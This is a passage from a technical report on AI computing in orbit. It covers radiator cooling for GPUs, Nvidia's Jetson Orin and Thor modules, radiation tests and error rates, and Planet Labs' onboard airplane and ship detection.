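Some discussions of cooling in orbit confuse the chip's temperature with the radiator's. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) quotes a January 2026 post in which Elon Musk claimed that GPUs "are designed to operate at" 370 K, or 97 °C. The paper then uses 370 K as the radiator temperature, which leaves 8 degrees between the radiator and a 105 °C chip. A vapor chamber might work with that small a difference. Gaalema and colleagues estimate 5 to 7 degrees, but for panels that spread one kilowatt over 2.9 m², so their estimate doesn't show that a compact 370 K radiator would work.

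Heat also makes the chip itself less efficient. Transistors leak more current as they get hotter, and chip designers compensate with types that leak less but need a higher voltage. Gaalema and colleagues estimated how this would affect a Rubin GPU by extrapolating from its normal operating point:

| Radiator temperature | Chip temperature | Clock speed, GHz | Energy per token, joules | Radiator area as a share of solar panel area |
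|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 35 °C, vapor chamber | 41 °C | 2.60 | 0.204 | 100% |
| 45 °C, liquid | 90 °C | 2.38 | 0.213 | 41% |
| 60 °C, liquid | 105 °C | 2.05 | 0.274 | 34% |
| 80 °C, hypothetical cooling | 105 °C | 2.05 | 0.274 | 27% |

Raising the radiator's temperature from 45 to 60 °C makes it 17% smaller for the same solar panels. But the GPU then uses 29% more energy per token, so the satellite produces fewer tokens. By my calculation, the 60 °C radiator is about 7% larger relative to the satellite's output.

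The 80 °C radiator would still be smaller by this measure, but it requires a temperature drop of only 25 degrees between chip and radiator, which Gaalema and colleagues present as speculation. Their other figures also need testing because they come from a single known operating point.

### Simulations of a GPU with too little cooling

An average temperature can hide hot spots within a chip package. Modern data-center GPUs have stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), beside the processor. The processor produces most of the heat, but the memory tolerates less heat.

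*Space-CIM* (Mugdho, Hasan and Wang, 2026) simulated this arrangement for a package similar to Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020. The simulated package had a processor drawing up to 320 W and six memory stacks drawing 80 W in total. Its radiator could shed 200 W at 85 °C, half the heat the package produces at full power. The processor had to slow down above 95 °C, and the safe limit for the memory was 85 °C.

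The processor developed a severe hot spot when the package ran at 195, 200 and 205 W, even though 195 W was below the radiator's capacity. It also heated the memory next to it, and both exceeded their temperature limits. Memory cells store data as electric charge, which leaks away faster when they are hot, so the memory has to spend more time refreshing them. At 85 °C this cut the usable memory speed to about 73% of normal, which could slow language models in particular.

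With the 200 W radiator, the GPU had to cut its clock speed by more than half to operate safely. The cut was so deep partly because the memory used 80 W, leaving only 120 W for a processor that could use 320 W.

The choice of radiator temperature accounts for some of the overheating. At 85 °C, the radiator was at the memory's limit, so any temperature drop between the memory and the radiator would push the memory over it. A radiator at 60 °C would leave 25 degrees of margin, but it would need almost 50% more area with Turyshev's allowances for absorbed heat and a blocked view.

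Mugdho and colleagues also assumed that the radiator could shed only 100 W/m², which they call conservative. With Turyshev's allowances, a surface at 85 °C would shed about 560 W/m². The simulated 200 W radiator would then need about 0.4 m² instead of 2 m², and one square meter could handle the whole 400 W package. The simulations are good evidence of what happens when a GPU has half the cooling it needs, but they don't show that a satellite would be unable to carry enough radiator area.

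The same caution applies to the paper's proposed solution, compute-in-memory chips, which do arithmetic inside the memory cells and so move less data. In the simulations, these chips heated evenly and performed up to 40 times as many operations per second as the GPU, but that figure is for a 100 W budget, at which the GPU could barely run. With enough cooling to run both at full speed, the new chips would be about 4 to 9 times as fast, based on the listed peaks, which also come from simulation.

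A Rubin GPU has eight memory stacks and draws 1,800 to 2,300 W, around five times as much as an A100. Its cold plate is better, but Nvidia would still have to cool the memory as well as the processor. Software could help when the radiator has trouble removing enough heat. *AI Infrastructure in Space* recommends scheduling work according to the current temperature and a forecast of how much heat the satellite can shed. This should be most useful in ordinary low orbits, where conditions change during each trip around Earth. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit has fewer cool periods to wait for.

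### Three radiator designs

Turyshev's example has separate radiators that unfold from the satellite, and coolant carries the heat to them. This is the most conventional of three published designs and the heaviest. At the assumed 5 kg/m², the radiators weigh 12.5 kg per kilowatt of computing. The range he considers realistic, 2 to 10 kg/m², would give 5 to 25 kg per kilowatt.

Gaalema and colleagues propose a design without a separate radiator. Its square panels are 1.7 m across and less than 7 mm thick, with solar cells on the front, a vapor chamber on the back and the chips in between. Each panel supplies a kilowatt for computing. The vapor chamber also supports the solar cells, which saves the weight of a frame. Because the radiating surface is as large as the solar array, it can run at only 35 °C and keep the chips at about 41 °C.

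The solar cells are much hotter, at 66 °C, and some of their heat leaks through the panel. Of the 460 W that each square meter of the back emits, 80 W come from the solar cells and 12 W from Earth, so the chips get only about 80% of the cooling capacity. The design also needs custom chips and a satellite 2.2 km long, with more than 16,000 panels. Nobody has yet analyzed how such a long, thin structure would twist, which Gaalema and colleagues consider their most urgent structural risk.

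*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes stringing thousands of small computers along a tether several kilometers long. Gravity keeps the tether taut and pointing toward Earth. Each computer has two round solar panels, about 2 kW of power and its own 2 by 3 m radiator. Pumps send water through cold plates and then through thin aluminum tubes with graphite fins. The water also flows through a housing around the electronics, where it helps shield them from radiation. The electronics would stay at about 80 °C.

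| Design | Radiator temperature | Radiator area per kW | Radiator mass per kW | Mass of the whole system per kW |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate radiators | 77 °C | 2.5 m² | 12.5 kg | 34–59 kg |
| Combined panels | 35 °C | 2.9 m² | 7.0 kg | 9 kg |
| Tethered computers | Not given; electronics at 80 °C | 3.0 m² | 2.5 kg | 5 kg |

The areas are similar, but the radiator masses differ by a factor of five, and the masses of the complete systems differ by even more. Most of that difference comes from the hardware mass per square meter assumed for each design.

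The tethered design looks too optimistic about the radiator's mass. Its 6 m² radiator weighs 5 kg, or 0.83 kg/m², less than half the low end of Turyshev's range. At 2 kg/m², the radiator alone would weigh 12 kg, more than the 10 kg that Bargatin and colleagues allow for an entire node. Even with a 5 kg radiator, the 2 kg of solar panels leave only about 3 kg for the processors, pumps, shielding and everything else. The radiator's area is more believable. Even if only one side emits, it has to shed just 333 W/m², which a panel near 80 °C can easily do.

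The combined panel, at 3.15 kg/m² including solar cells and chips, is also very light compared with existing hardware. Gaalema and colleagues list 6 kg/m² for a recent International Space Station solar array, which has no computers or radiator built in. Until someone builds and tests one of the lighter designs, Turyshev's figures are the safer basis for estimating what a module would need.

### Whether cooling is easy or impossible in orbit

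Some supporters of orbital data centers count cooling among the advantages. Tom's Hardware reports that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and Blue Origin, cited simpler cooling as one of the main reasons to build data centers in space. Sun and colleagues argue that the low background temperature of space could greatly reduce the energy spent on cooling, which they put at about 58% of the electricity used by data centers on the ground.

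That share is much too high for a modern AI data center. Supermicro's plan runs 16 Vera Rubin racks on a total supply of 5 MW. At 227 kW each, the racks account for 3.6 MW, or 73%, which leaves at most 27% for cooling and everything else. In Turyshev's satellite, equipment other than the computers uses 20% of the power. The two shares cover different things, but a large saving looks unlikely.

The coldness of space also helps less than it seems to. The vacuum around a satellite slows heat loss, as it does in a vacuum flask of coffee. Mugdho and colleagues set the surroundings of their 85 °C radiator at 140 K, or −133 °C. Lowering that to absolute zero would increase the heat it sheds by only about 2%. The radiator's own temperature and size matter much more.

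But cooling doesn't make orbital data centers impossible. In Turyshev's example, each kilowatt of computing needs 5.6 m² of solar panels and 2.5 m² of radiator. At 45 °C, the radiator would need about 4.3 m², still less than the solar panels, though it would weigh more than they do. Both areas grow in proportion to power, so a company that can build and unfold enough solar panels to run a module should be able to do the same with the radiators, if it can afford to launch them.

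Satellites already in service give some support to this. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* estimates that a Starlink V2 mini, one of SpaceX's internet satellites, would need 19 m² of two-sided radiator to shed 40 kW at 370 K. The real radiators appear two to three times smaller in pictures, and the paper suggests that the solar cells may produce less than 40 kW or that some of the power goes into batteries. By the same formula, radiators of that size could shed about 13 to 20 kW, still several times the heat output of one Vera Rubin board. This estimate is generous because it assumes perfect emission and no absorbed heat.

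*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* also concludes that a 100 kW satellite could plausibly shed its heat without pumps. The paper's formula gives 94 m² of emitting surface, but adding Turyshev's allowances raises this to about 150 m². Spreading heat over that area without pumps would be difficult if the chips were all in one place.

The problem is worse for larger systems. Kyber Galaxy, Nvidia's later 72-GPU system, also depends on radiators, according to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026). Turyshev calculates that a megawatt of computing would need 2,500 m² of radiator, the area of a square 50 m on each side, with a mass of 12.5 tonnes. Coolant would have to travel tens of meters to reach the far edges.

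A bigger radiator is also more likely to be hit by a tiny meteoroid or a piece of debris. If a 10 m² panel had a 90% chance of finishing its mission without a puncture, a 100 m² panel would have only a 35% chance. One hole could drain an undivided coolant loop. Engineers can split the radiator into sections that valves can seal off, but the valves, sensors and spare sections add weight.

The satellite would have to respond quickly to a leak or a failed pump. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, calculates that if part of the system loses cooling while its chips are 25 degrees below their temperature limit, they will reach that limit in about a minute. Operators on the ground might not be in contact by then, so the satellite needs to detect the fault and cut power to the chips by itself.

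## Jetson Orin and IGX Thor, the small computers already on sale

A small computer avoids most of the cooling problem. A Jetson AGX Orin draws at most 60 watts, so a 45 °C radiator of about 0.25 m² would be enough, compared with about 20 m² for a full-power Vera Rubin board. The heat still has to leave the chip quickly. Sewtz and Lampariello (2025), in *Feasibility of a COTS GPU-Based On-board AI Platform for Robotic Space Missions*, considered a 15-watt Jetson on an aluminum block 9 cm square and 1 cm thick. With no other cooling, the block would warm from 20 °C to the 80 °C limit in 13 minutes. Filling it with wax, which absorbs heat as it melts, would extend this to almost 23 minutes. That could be long enough for a satellite that runs its AI computer only while passing over a target.

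### Speed, memory and power

Jetson Orin is a family of seven modules that Nvidia began releasing in 2022 for robots and other machines that process data on board. Each module is a circuit board holding a CPU, an Ampere-generation GPU and their memory. The smallest measure 70 by 45 mm. A satellite builder plugs the module into a larger board that supplies power and connects the cameras and radios.

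The name Thor covers several newer products built around a chip with a Blackwell GPU. Jetson Thor, on sale since August 2025, is for robots. IGX Thor is for equipment such as medical devices and factory machines, and another version is for cars. The Jetson and IGX modules have the same peak speed, which is one reason reports mix them up.

The table compares Nvidia's figures for some of these modules with those for two data-center GPUs. All the speeds assume sparsity. Without it, the Orin NX's speed falls from 100 to 50 trillion operations per second, according to Nvidia's data sheet.

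| Computer | Peak speed, trillion operations per second | Number format | Memory, GB | Power, W |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Jetson Orin Nano | 40 | 8-bit | 8 | 7–15 |
| Jetson Orin NX | 100 | 8-bit | 16 | 10–25 |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 275 | 8-bit | 64 | 15–60 |
| Jetson AGX Orin Industrial | 248 | 8-bit | 64 | 15–75 |
| Jetson Thor (T5000) | 2,070 | 4-bit | 128 | 40–130 |
| H100 GPU | 3,958 | 8-bit | 80 | up to 700 |
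| Rubin GPU | 50,000 | 4-bit | 288 | 1,800–2,300 |

The Orin figures are for the original power settings. Nvidia later added a "Super" mode that runs the Nano and NX faster at higher power.

Nvidia's larger chips do more work per watt than these small modules. At full power, the H100's peak speed per watt is about a quarter higher than the AGX Orin's, and Rubin's lead over Thor is wider. But a Jetson can run on the 10 to 30 watts available on a very small satellite, or on a modest share of a larger satellite's power.

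Jetson computers are also cheap by the standards of space hardware. Nvidia charged $1,999 for the AGX Orin developer kit at its launch in 2022, $249 for an Orin Nano kit in December 2024 and $3,499 for the Jetson Thor kit in August 2025. These kits are for writing and testing software on a desk. A flight computer also needs a custom board, an enclosure and testing, which can easily cost more than the module.

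### What IGX Thor adds

IGX Thor's extra features matter mainly to companies that must prove a machine is safe and keep it in service for years. Its functional safety hardware checks the computer for faults while it runs and can put the machine into a safe state. Nvidia promises ten years of supply and support, including updates to its business software. The March press release listed secure boot among IGX Thor's features, but it is available on Jetson modules too.

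Long support suits a satellite operator who wants to fly the same design for several years, but the support period is separate from the hardware's operating life. Nvidia's data sheet for the Orin NX lists an operating life of five years of continuous use, about as long as a typical mission in low orbit. The industrial version of the AGX Orin has a ten-year life and, unlike the Orin NX, memory with industrial-grade error correction.

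Network World reported that IGX Thor provides eight times the compute of the "previous gold standard" for AI in space, apparently meaning Orin. The figure probably comes from dividing Thor's 2,070 by the industrial Orin's 248, which gives 8.3. Like the factor of 25 for the Space-1 module, this ratio compares the new chip's speed with 4-bit numbers to the old chip's speed with 8-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers on both, Thor is about four times as fast.

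Nvidia also advertises up to 5,581 trillion operations per second for IGX Thor, but that total includes a separate graphics card that can draw 300 watts by itself. Few satellites that now carry a Jetson could power it.

### Which models fit

Memory limits the size of the model a computer can run. A weight stored in 4 bits takes half a byte, so a language model with 8 billion weights needs 4 GB and one with 70 billion needs 35 GB, plus some memory for the text it is processing. The 8-billion-weight model fits on an Orin Nano, while the 70-billion-weight model needs an AGX Orin or a Thor. A model with 120 billion weights takes 60 GB and is practical only on Thor. A single Rubin GPU could hold a model with around 500 billion weights. Models that detect clouds, ships or fires in images are far smaller, often with tens of millions of weights, and fit on any of these modules.

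Even when a model fits in memory, its speed is limited by how fast the computer can read the weights for each token. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (2024) lists a memory speed of 204.8 GB per second for the AGX Orin. Dividing this by the 35 GB of weights in the 70-billion-parameter model gives a ceiling of about 6 tokens per second. Thor's memory reads 273 GB per second, which raises the ceiling only to about 8, although Thor's advantage in arithmetic is much larger. Rubin's ceiling is around 550 or more.

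Thor's extra arithmetic helps more with images, or with reading a long prompt, because the chip can reuse each weight many times after loading it. The extra arithmetic is therefore the more useful improvement for a satellite that analyzes its own pictures. A service that answers questions from thousands of people on the ground would need a data-center chip.

### Making a commercial chip fit for orbit

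Some manufacturers sell "hardened" chips, which are redesigned to resist radiation. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* reports that Starlink uses hardened versions of two commercial designs. The paper rules out hardening for AI in orbit because it is expensive, reduces performance and relies on manufacturing technology several generations old. According to Sewtz and Lampariello, many hardened processors perform about as well as ordinary CPUs from the early 2000s. Builders who want a modern GPU therefore use a commercial one, find out how it fails under radiation and design the satellite to handle those failures.

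Engineers usually measure a board's tolerance to total radiation dose by running it near cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that emits gamma rays, and checking it until something fails. The dose is measured in kilorads (krad), each equal to 1,000 rads. The test compresses decades of exposure into minutes or hours, but some kinds of voltage regulator degrade more when the same dose arrives slowly, so a fast test can overstate a board's tolerance.

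Gamma rays don't reproduce the effects of a single energetic particle, so engineers also aim a beam of protons from an accelerator at the chip while it runs software, then count the errors. Protons cause many of the errors in low orbit, but cosmic rays also contain heavier nuclei, such as iron, which leave a denser trail of charge. A chip that passes a proton test may still be vulnerable to these nuclei. They can trigger a latch-up, in which part of the chip becomes a short circuit and may burn out unless something cuts the power.

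Shielding reduces the total radiation dose much more than it reduces bit flips. Sewtz and Lampariello simulated 10 mm of aluminum around a Jetson in a 500 km orbit tilted 40 degrees to the equator. The shield cut the flow of electrons from about 76,000 to 1.2 per square centimeter per second, but cut the flow of protons only from 121 to 29. Collisions in the aluminum also produced a small flow of neutrons. The dose inside was 184 rad in a year, well within what a Jetson can tolerate, but enough protons remained to flip bits. Aluminum that thick weighs 27 kg per square meter, so a case for a small computer adds a few kilograms.

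The satellite has to handle the remaining errors as they happen. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each piece of data so it can repair one flipped bit and usually detect two. A watchdog is a timer that the computer must keep resetting. If the computer freezes, the timer runs out and a separate circuit restarts the computer. Another circuit can cut the power when it detects the surge of current from a latch-up.

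Sewtz and Lampariello's design for the German Aerospace Center combines several of these methods. A slow, hardened processor supervises the Jetson, which must send it a regular signal. After an error, the system first restarts the affected AI program, then its software environment and finally the whole computer. If the stored files may be corrupt, the hardened processor rewrites them from a protected copy. The Jetson also shuts down in the worst parts of the South Atlantic Anomaly, where Earth's inner radiation belt comes closest to the ground. The center plans a first flight in 2027 and a satellite-servicing mission in 2028.

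Restarts don't catch unnoticed wrong answers. The surest defense is to run the same job on three computers and accept the answer that at least two give. Three Jetsons at 15 watts each need 45 watts, while three Rubin GPUs would need at least 5.4 kW, plus the solar panels and radiators to match, so tripling every job is much less attractive for a data center than for a small satellite.

### Radiation tests of Jetson Orin

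Felix, Slater and colleagues tested the Jetson Orin NX's tolerance to radiation, according to the program for IEEE's Space Computing Conference (IEEE, 2024). Sewtz and Lampariello report that it tolerated more than 36 krad, compared with roughly 16 krad for early boards of the older Jetson Nano.

The larger AGX Orin did less well. Slater, Rutherford and colleagues exposed it to cobalt-60 and a proton beam to see whether it could serve on US Space Force missions (*Single Event Effects and Total Ionizing Dose Radiation Testing of NVIDIA Jetson*, 2023). Initial results put its operating limit at 19 krad. They had expected the main chip to tolerate radiation fairly well and the parts around it, such as memory and voltage regulators, to be more sensitive. Both modules use versions of the Orin chip, so the surrounding parts may explain much of the difference, although samples also vary.

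Even so, Sewtz and Lampariello prefer the industrial AGX Orin to the Orin NX because its error-correcting memory would help from the first day. A higher dose limit would be of no practical use to them, since in their orbit, behind 10 mm of aluminum, it would take about a century to accumulate 19 krad. The AGX Orin is bigger, heavier and hotter than the Orin NX, which they keep as a fallback.

Aitech, which makes rugged computers, tested a finished product based on the industrial AGX Orin in May 2025. *Radiation tolerant S-A2300 AI supercomputer completes LEO mission testing with successful results* (Oxford, 2025) reports that the company exposed the running computer to cobalt-60 at 2,815 rad per minute. The computer received 10 krad, which takes less than four minutes at that rate, and passed every check of its processors, storage and connections. Aitech also says the computer will withstand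 20 krad in orbit behind 5 to 7.5 mm of aluminum, but that figure comes from simulations, and the exposure test shows only that the limit is above 10 krad.

*Proton evaluation of single event effects in the NVIDIA GPU Orin SoM* (2024) examined how often the Orin NX makes errors, which these doses don't indicate. Earlier experiments on such modules recorded that one had crashed but not which part was responsible. The researchers traced faults to particular components using the chip's own error reports, which exist partly for safety because Orin is also meant for cars. They say they are the first to publish observations of errors inside an embedded GPU under radiation.

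In May 2025, Lembit Sihver of Cosmic Shielding presented proton and heavy-ion tests of an Orin chip behind shielding, according to the G-RADNEXT Workshop's *Session Program* (2025).

According to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Jetson in Lunar Orbit Signals Commercial GPUs Are Ready for Spaceflight*, an Orin NX wrapped in Cosmic Shielding's material launched in August 2024 in a small satellite built by Aethero and ran calculations with few radiation errors. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes a flight of the Jetson TX2 NX, which is two generations older than Orin. Six and twelve months after launch, its operators checked every stored file and found no corruption. They also saw no sign of radiation effects during their experiments, though they ran no test that checked the GPU's arithmetic. These results are encouraging, but the computer was off most of the time, so they are weak evidence of how one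 that runs all day would perform.

### What "radiation approved" could mean for Thor

Nvidia's space product page gives no figures to support Huang's remark that Thor is "radiation approved". There is no general certificate that a computer is fit for space. Each mission's engineers decide what is acceptable for its orbit, duration and tolerance of errors, so approval for one satellite may not apply to another.

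Nvidia has been more specific about older hardware. When it introduced the AGX Orin Industrial, Nvidia cited proton tests that the European Space Agency and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center ran on the previous generation, Xavier. Sewtz and Lampariello review tests of the Jetson Nano, Xavier and Orin, but not of Thor.

Huang may have had a private test in mind, perhaps by a customer such as Planet, which had reportedly tested a Thor for use in space. Without published results, his statement is weak evidence. Good results for Orin don't show how Thor would perform under radiation, because Thor has a different chip, different memory and a newer manufacturing process. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that chips became less sensitive to single particles as their transistors shrank, but that this trend stops at the 5-nanometer generation. A buyer should ask Nvidia for Thor's dose limit and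 its error rates under both protons and heavy ions.

### Google's test of a data-center chip

The best public evidence of how a large AI chip behaves under radiation comes from Google's test of Trillium, a chip it designs for its own data centers. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used a 67 MeV proton beam from a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, at the University of California, Davis. The beam was 8 cm wide, enough to cover the processor and its high-bandwidth memory. They fired it from below so the main heat sink wouldn't block the protons and the chip could run at full power. The chip ran memory tests, arithmetic tests and a complete language-model workload during the exposure.

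The memory was the part most sensitive to radiation dose. Its stress tests became irregular after 2 krad, while the other tests kept working up to 15 krad, the highest dose tried. The team found no permanent failure caused by the dose, but they tested only one chip to 15 krad, so the result doesn't show how much chips vary.

The time needed to reach these doses depends on the orbit. Bargatin and colleagues estimate about 1 krad a year for their tethered data center at 1,600 km, even with some 20 mm of water and aluminum around the electronics, against Google's 150 rad a year at 650 km. Dividing the test results by these rates gives:

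| Test result | Dose, krad | Years at 650 km | Years at 1,600 km |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trillium memory becomes irregular | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| Aitech's Orin computer still working | 10 | 67 | 10 |
| Rest of Trillium still working | 15 | 100 | 15 |
| AGX Orin reaches its limit | 19 | 127 | 19 |
| Orin NX still within its tolerance | 36 | 240 | 36 |

These times show that the total dose is unlikely to end a five-year mission in a well-shielded low orbit. Thinner shielding would shorten them by letting many more electrons through. They aren't predictions of how long a computer will last, since its batteries, solder and pumps will fail in much less than a century.

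The higher orbit avoids Earth's shadow but leaves less radiation margin. Bargatin and colleagues argue that their hardware would last five years, citing the 15 krad result and earlier NASA tests in which commercial GPUs survived up to 6 krad. But memory like Trillium's would pass 2 krad, the dose at which irregularities appeared, after two years. The irregularities might be manageable, since the full language-model workload kept running well beyond that dose. A designer would still need to find out how they affect stored data before relying on the chip for another three years.

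### Errors a Rubin GPU might have

Google also measured how often particles caused errors. At 150 rad a year, its rates work out as follows for one Trillium chip and its host computer:

| Error | Dose per event, rad | Average time between events |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong result with no warning | 17 | 41 days |
| Memory error that correction can't repair | 44 | 107 days |
| Crash from the host's memory | 400 | 2.7 years |
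| Crash from the host's CPU | 450 | 3 years |
| Crash from the AI chip | 5,000 | 33 years |

The most frequent error, which is also the hardest to notice, comes mainly from the chip's arithmetic circuits and the small, fast memory built into them. Google estimates about one wrong result in 3 million for a chip that answers one request per second. That rate is probably acceptable for a chatbot, but less so for a satellite steering away from a collision. In a group of 1,000 chips training one model, an unnoticed error would occur about once an hour. Google says the effect on training needs further study.

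A Rubin GPU is likely to have more errors than a Trillium chip because there is more of it for particles to hit. It has nine times Trillium's 32 GB of stacked memory. If uncorrectable errors rose in proportion, one would occur about every 12 days instead of every 107, but Rubin's memory is a newer type with different error correction, so the real rate could be several times higher or lower. Rubin's two large processor dies are also a bigger target, and they use a 3-nanometer process, a scale at which shrinking transistors no longer reliably reduces errors.

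The 2 krad result matters for the same reason. Rubin depends on the same general kind of stacked memory, and if one stack became unreliable, the GPU might lose part of its capacity or stop working. If Rubin's memory tolerates as much radiation as Trillium's, it would have a nearly threefold safety margin over five years in Google's orbit. Nvidia could check this with a few days of beam time. The test should cover the whole board, because on Google's figures the host computer would crash far more often than the AI chip.

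## Planet Labs: analysing images on the satellite

Planet Labs is the only one of Nvidia's six partners whose main business is photographing Earth. Three NASA scientists founded the San Francisco company in 2010. Its Dove satellites photograph nearly all of the world's land once a day at 3.7 meters per pixel, and its newer Pelican satellites turn to photograph chosen places at 50 cm per pixel. The Next Web's *Planet Labs is not selling satellite images* (2026) counted nine Pelicans after a launch in May 2026, and Pelican-11 followed in July. Litwintschik (2026), in *Planet Labs' Open Satellite Feed*, found 97 satellites in the company's own orbit feed in September 2026, though press reports often put the whole fleet at more than 200. Most of Planet's revenue comes from subscriptions to these images.

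Planet announced a collaboration with Nvidia on the day Nvidia presented the Space-1 module. According to Planet Labs' *Planet to Build World’s First GPU-Native AI Engine for Planetary Intelligence*, the companies planned to move image processing from CPUs to GPUs, sharpen Dove images with generative AI and build a searchable index of the daily pictures. The goal was to turn raw pixels into usable information "in a few seconds instead of hours". Planet was still working with Nvidia "to demonstrate" the faster processing. The release gives no price or deadline.

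Those few seconds include the computing but not delivery to the customer. Three weeks later, Planet reported its first detection in orbit, and its chief executive, Will Marshall, spoke of cutting the wait for an answer from hours to minutes.

### From an airport to an alert

Planet Labs (2024) announced in June 2024 that its Pelican-2 satellite would carry a Jetson. *Planet Successfully Runs AI in Space* (Planet Labs, 2026) describes airplane detection on a different satellite, Pelican-4. On 25 March 2026, Pelican-4 photographed the airport at Alice Springs, in central Australia, from an altitude of 500 km. A model on its Jetson Orin then found airplanes in the picture "in moments". Planet reported an accuracy of 80% but no exact times or file sizes. The camera's specifications allow a rough estimate of both.

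A square scene as wide as the strip the camera photographs is 8 km on a side, and the satellite passes over it in about a second. The scene contains 16,000 × 16,000, or 256 million, pixels. At two bytes per pixel, one color band takes up 512 MB.

On the ground, Planet corrects images before analyzing them. Atmospheric compensation removes the effect of haze. Orthorectification removes the distortion caused by hills and the camera's angle, so that every pixel has the right map position. Pelican-4's model worked on the raw image. Planet plans to have the satellite correct positions too, because customers need an airplane's latitude and longitude.

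Detection models usually work on small pictures, so software has to divide up a large scene. *A Generic On-Board AI Processing Chain for Earth Observation* (2026), by engineers at Thales Alenia Space and two partners, describes reusable software that cuts the scene into tiles, runs the model on each and joins the results into one map or list. With tiles 640 pixels wide, the 8 km scene makes 625 of them. YOLOv5s, a small, widely used detector, needs about 16.5 billion operations per tile, or 10 trillion for the whole scene. According to Nvidia, the Pelicans carry the AGX Orin, which can do about 137 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity. Even at a tenth of that speed, the Orin would finish in under a second. Planet's own model may be larger, but "in moments" is believable.

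Planet's software writes its results as GeoTIFF, an image format with map positions, and GeoJSON, a text format for shapes and labels on a map. An entry with one airplane's outline, label and confidence score takes roughly 300 bytes. Thirty such entries would take 9 kilobytes, about 1/57,000 of the image's size.

When the satellite is over a ground station, a radio running at 10 gigabits per second could send the whole band in 0.4 seconds, so this saving matters mainly when no station is in view. Planet plans to use links between satellites, and even a slow relay at 100 kilobits per second could carry the alert in less than a second, while the image would take more than 11 hours. A Pelican could therefore send the alert immediately and keep the image until it next passes over a station. Planet hasn't reported whether the Alice Springs result traveled this way or how long it took to arrive.

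### How accurate the detections are

The 80% figure could be recall, the share of real airplanes that the model finds, or precision, the share of its detections that are real airplanes. If there were 50 airplanes at the airport, 80% recall would mean that the model missed ten, while 80% precision would mean that one in five of its detections was false. Planet Labs is trying to improve both, but it didn't specify which one it had measured or how many airplanes were in the picture. Alice Springs, where airlines store unused jets in the open in dry air, is also an easier place for a test than a crowded airport under broken cloud would be.

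Using raw images need not reduce accuracy much. *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) describes three small detectors trained on simulated raw images. The researchers made these images from 47 satellite scenes containing more than 24,000 ships by adding blur and noise and enlarging the pixels. Moderate blur or noise alone made little difference, while severe blur and noise together caused the largest losses. Going from 1-meter to 2-meter pixels generally lowered the detection score by 3.9 to 7.8 percentage points. The researchers trained each detector only once per setting, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

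Dorise, Bellizzi and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining raw data complexity to improve satellite onboard processing*, found that detectors trained on raw images did about as well as those trained on corrected images at low and medium confidence, but had trouble locating the edges of objects at high confidence. Such a model might count airplanes correctly but misjudge the lengths that help an analyst identify their type.

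CogniSAT-6, a small satellite with a non-Nvidia AI computer, has provided more detailed results. Castro Traba, Hendrix and colleagues (2026), in *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain*, used it to look for ships that had moved between two images taken days apart. The onboard software detects ships at least 60 meters long and matches them between the two images by position and size. It leaves out the ships that have stayed put and reports only the others through a relay satellite. This reduces the data from gigabytes to bytes and the delay from hours to minutes.

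The team tested ten pairs of images, three of them in orbit. Precision and recall were above 80% for all but one pair, but these scores count a match as correct even if a similar ship had taken the first one's place. When the team checked identities using the ships' radio transponders, some scores fell to about a third. Off Dakar, the software matched eight of ten ships with transponders, plus one that wasn't transmitting. At Port Said, where clouds hid most of the ships, it found 9 of 30 matches. Its first attempt there found none because errors in the images' map positions made it compare the wrong areas, and the team had to turn off the check for overlapping areas to get any matches. Such errors can make an onboard system's alerts useless even if it recognizes every ship.

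### Thor and the Owl satellites

Planet's March release gives few details of the company's Thor test. Planet called the hardware the "IGX Jetson Thor module", which combines the names of two separate products. It published no results and didn't say whether the test involved radiation, vibration or only software, so the release doesn't explain Huang's remark about radiation approval.

Planet Labs planned to put Thor on its next-generation Pelican satellites and its new Owl fleet. In December, Nvidia mentioned Orin for Pelican and Thor for Owl, so it is unclear whether the first of the new Pelicans will have Thor.

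The new Pelicans are closer to launch. In May, Planet expected the first launches later in 2026. According to Planet Labs' *Planet Opens State-of-the-Art Satellite Manufacturing in Berlin* (2026), the company's new German factory was due to begin making these 300 kg satellites in the autumn and complete the first by the end of the year. The factory can expand to make up to 60 a year.

Planet announced Owl in October 2025 (Via Satellite, 2026), but the company's March and April 2026 releases give no launch date. Owl is meant to photograph the land as often as the Doves do, with pixels of about 1 meter. It would produce nearly 14 times as many pixels as the Doves over the same area, so Planet would have much more to gain from choosing in orbit what to send first.

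### Processing the full images on the ground

Planet still has to process the full images on the ground, where GPUs could also save time. Nvidia recommends its RTX PRO 6000 server GPU for this work but doesn't explain the "up to 100x" claim made for it. Planet promises a gain of "orders of magnitude", also without a measurement. Even a hundredfold speedup would only cut an hour of computing to 36 seconds. To get from hours to a few seconds, Planet would probably also have to stop processing images in batches, where the first images to arrive wait for the rest. Marshall named batch processing on CPUs as part of the problem.

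The total gain also depends on how much of the work the GPU takes over. If 90% of the processing becomes 100 times faster and the other 10% stays the same, the whole job speeds up by a factor of only

$$\frac{1}{0.10 + 0.90/100} \approx 9.2.$$

Planet has a good reason for its plan to move its heaviest processing steps entirely onto GPUs. Software written for Nvidia's CUDA could run in the cloud, at a ground station or on a Thor in orbit, so Planet wouldn't need to write a separate version for each.

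Planet is using CorrDiff, Nvidia's weather software, to make the Doves' images look sharper. One neural network predicts an average result, which tends to be too smooth. A second network, a diffusion model, then adds fine detail by starting with random noise and removing it step by step until the result fits the coarse input.

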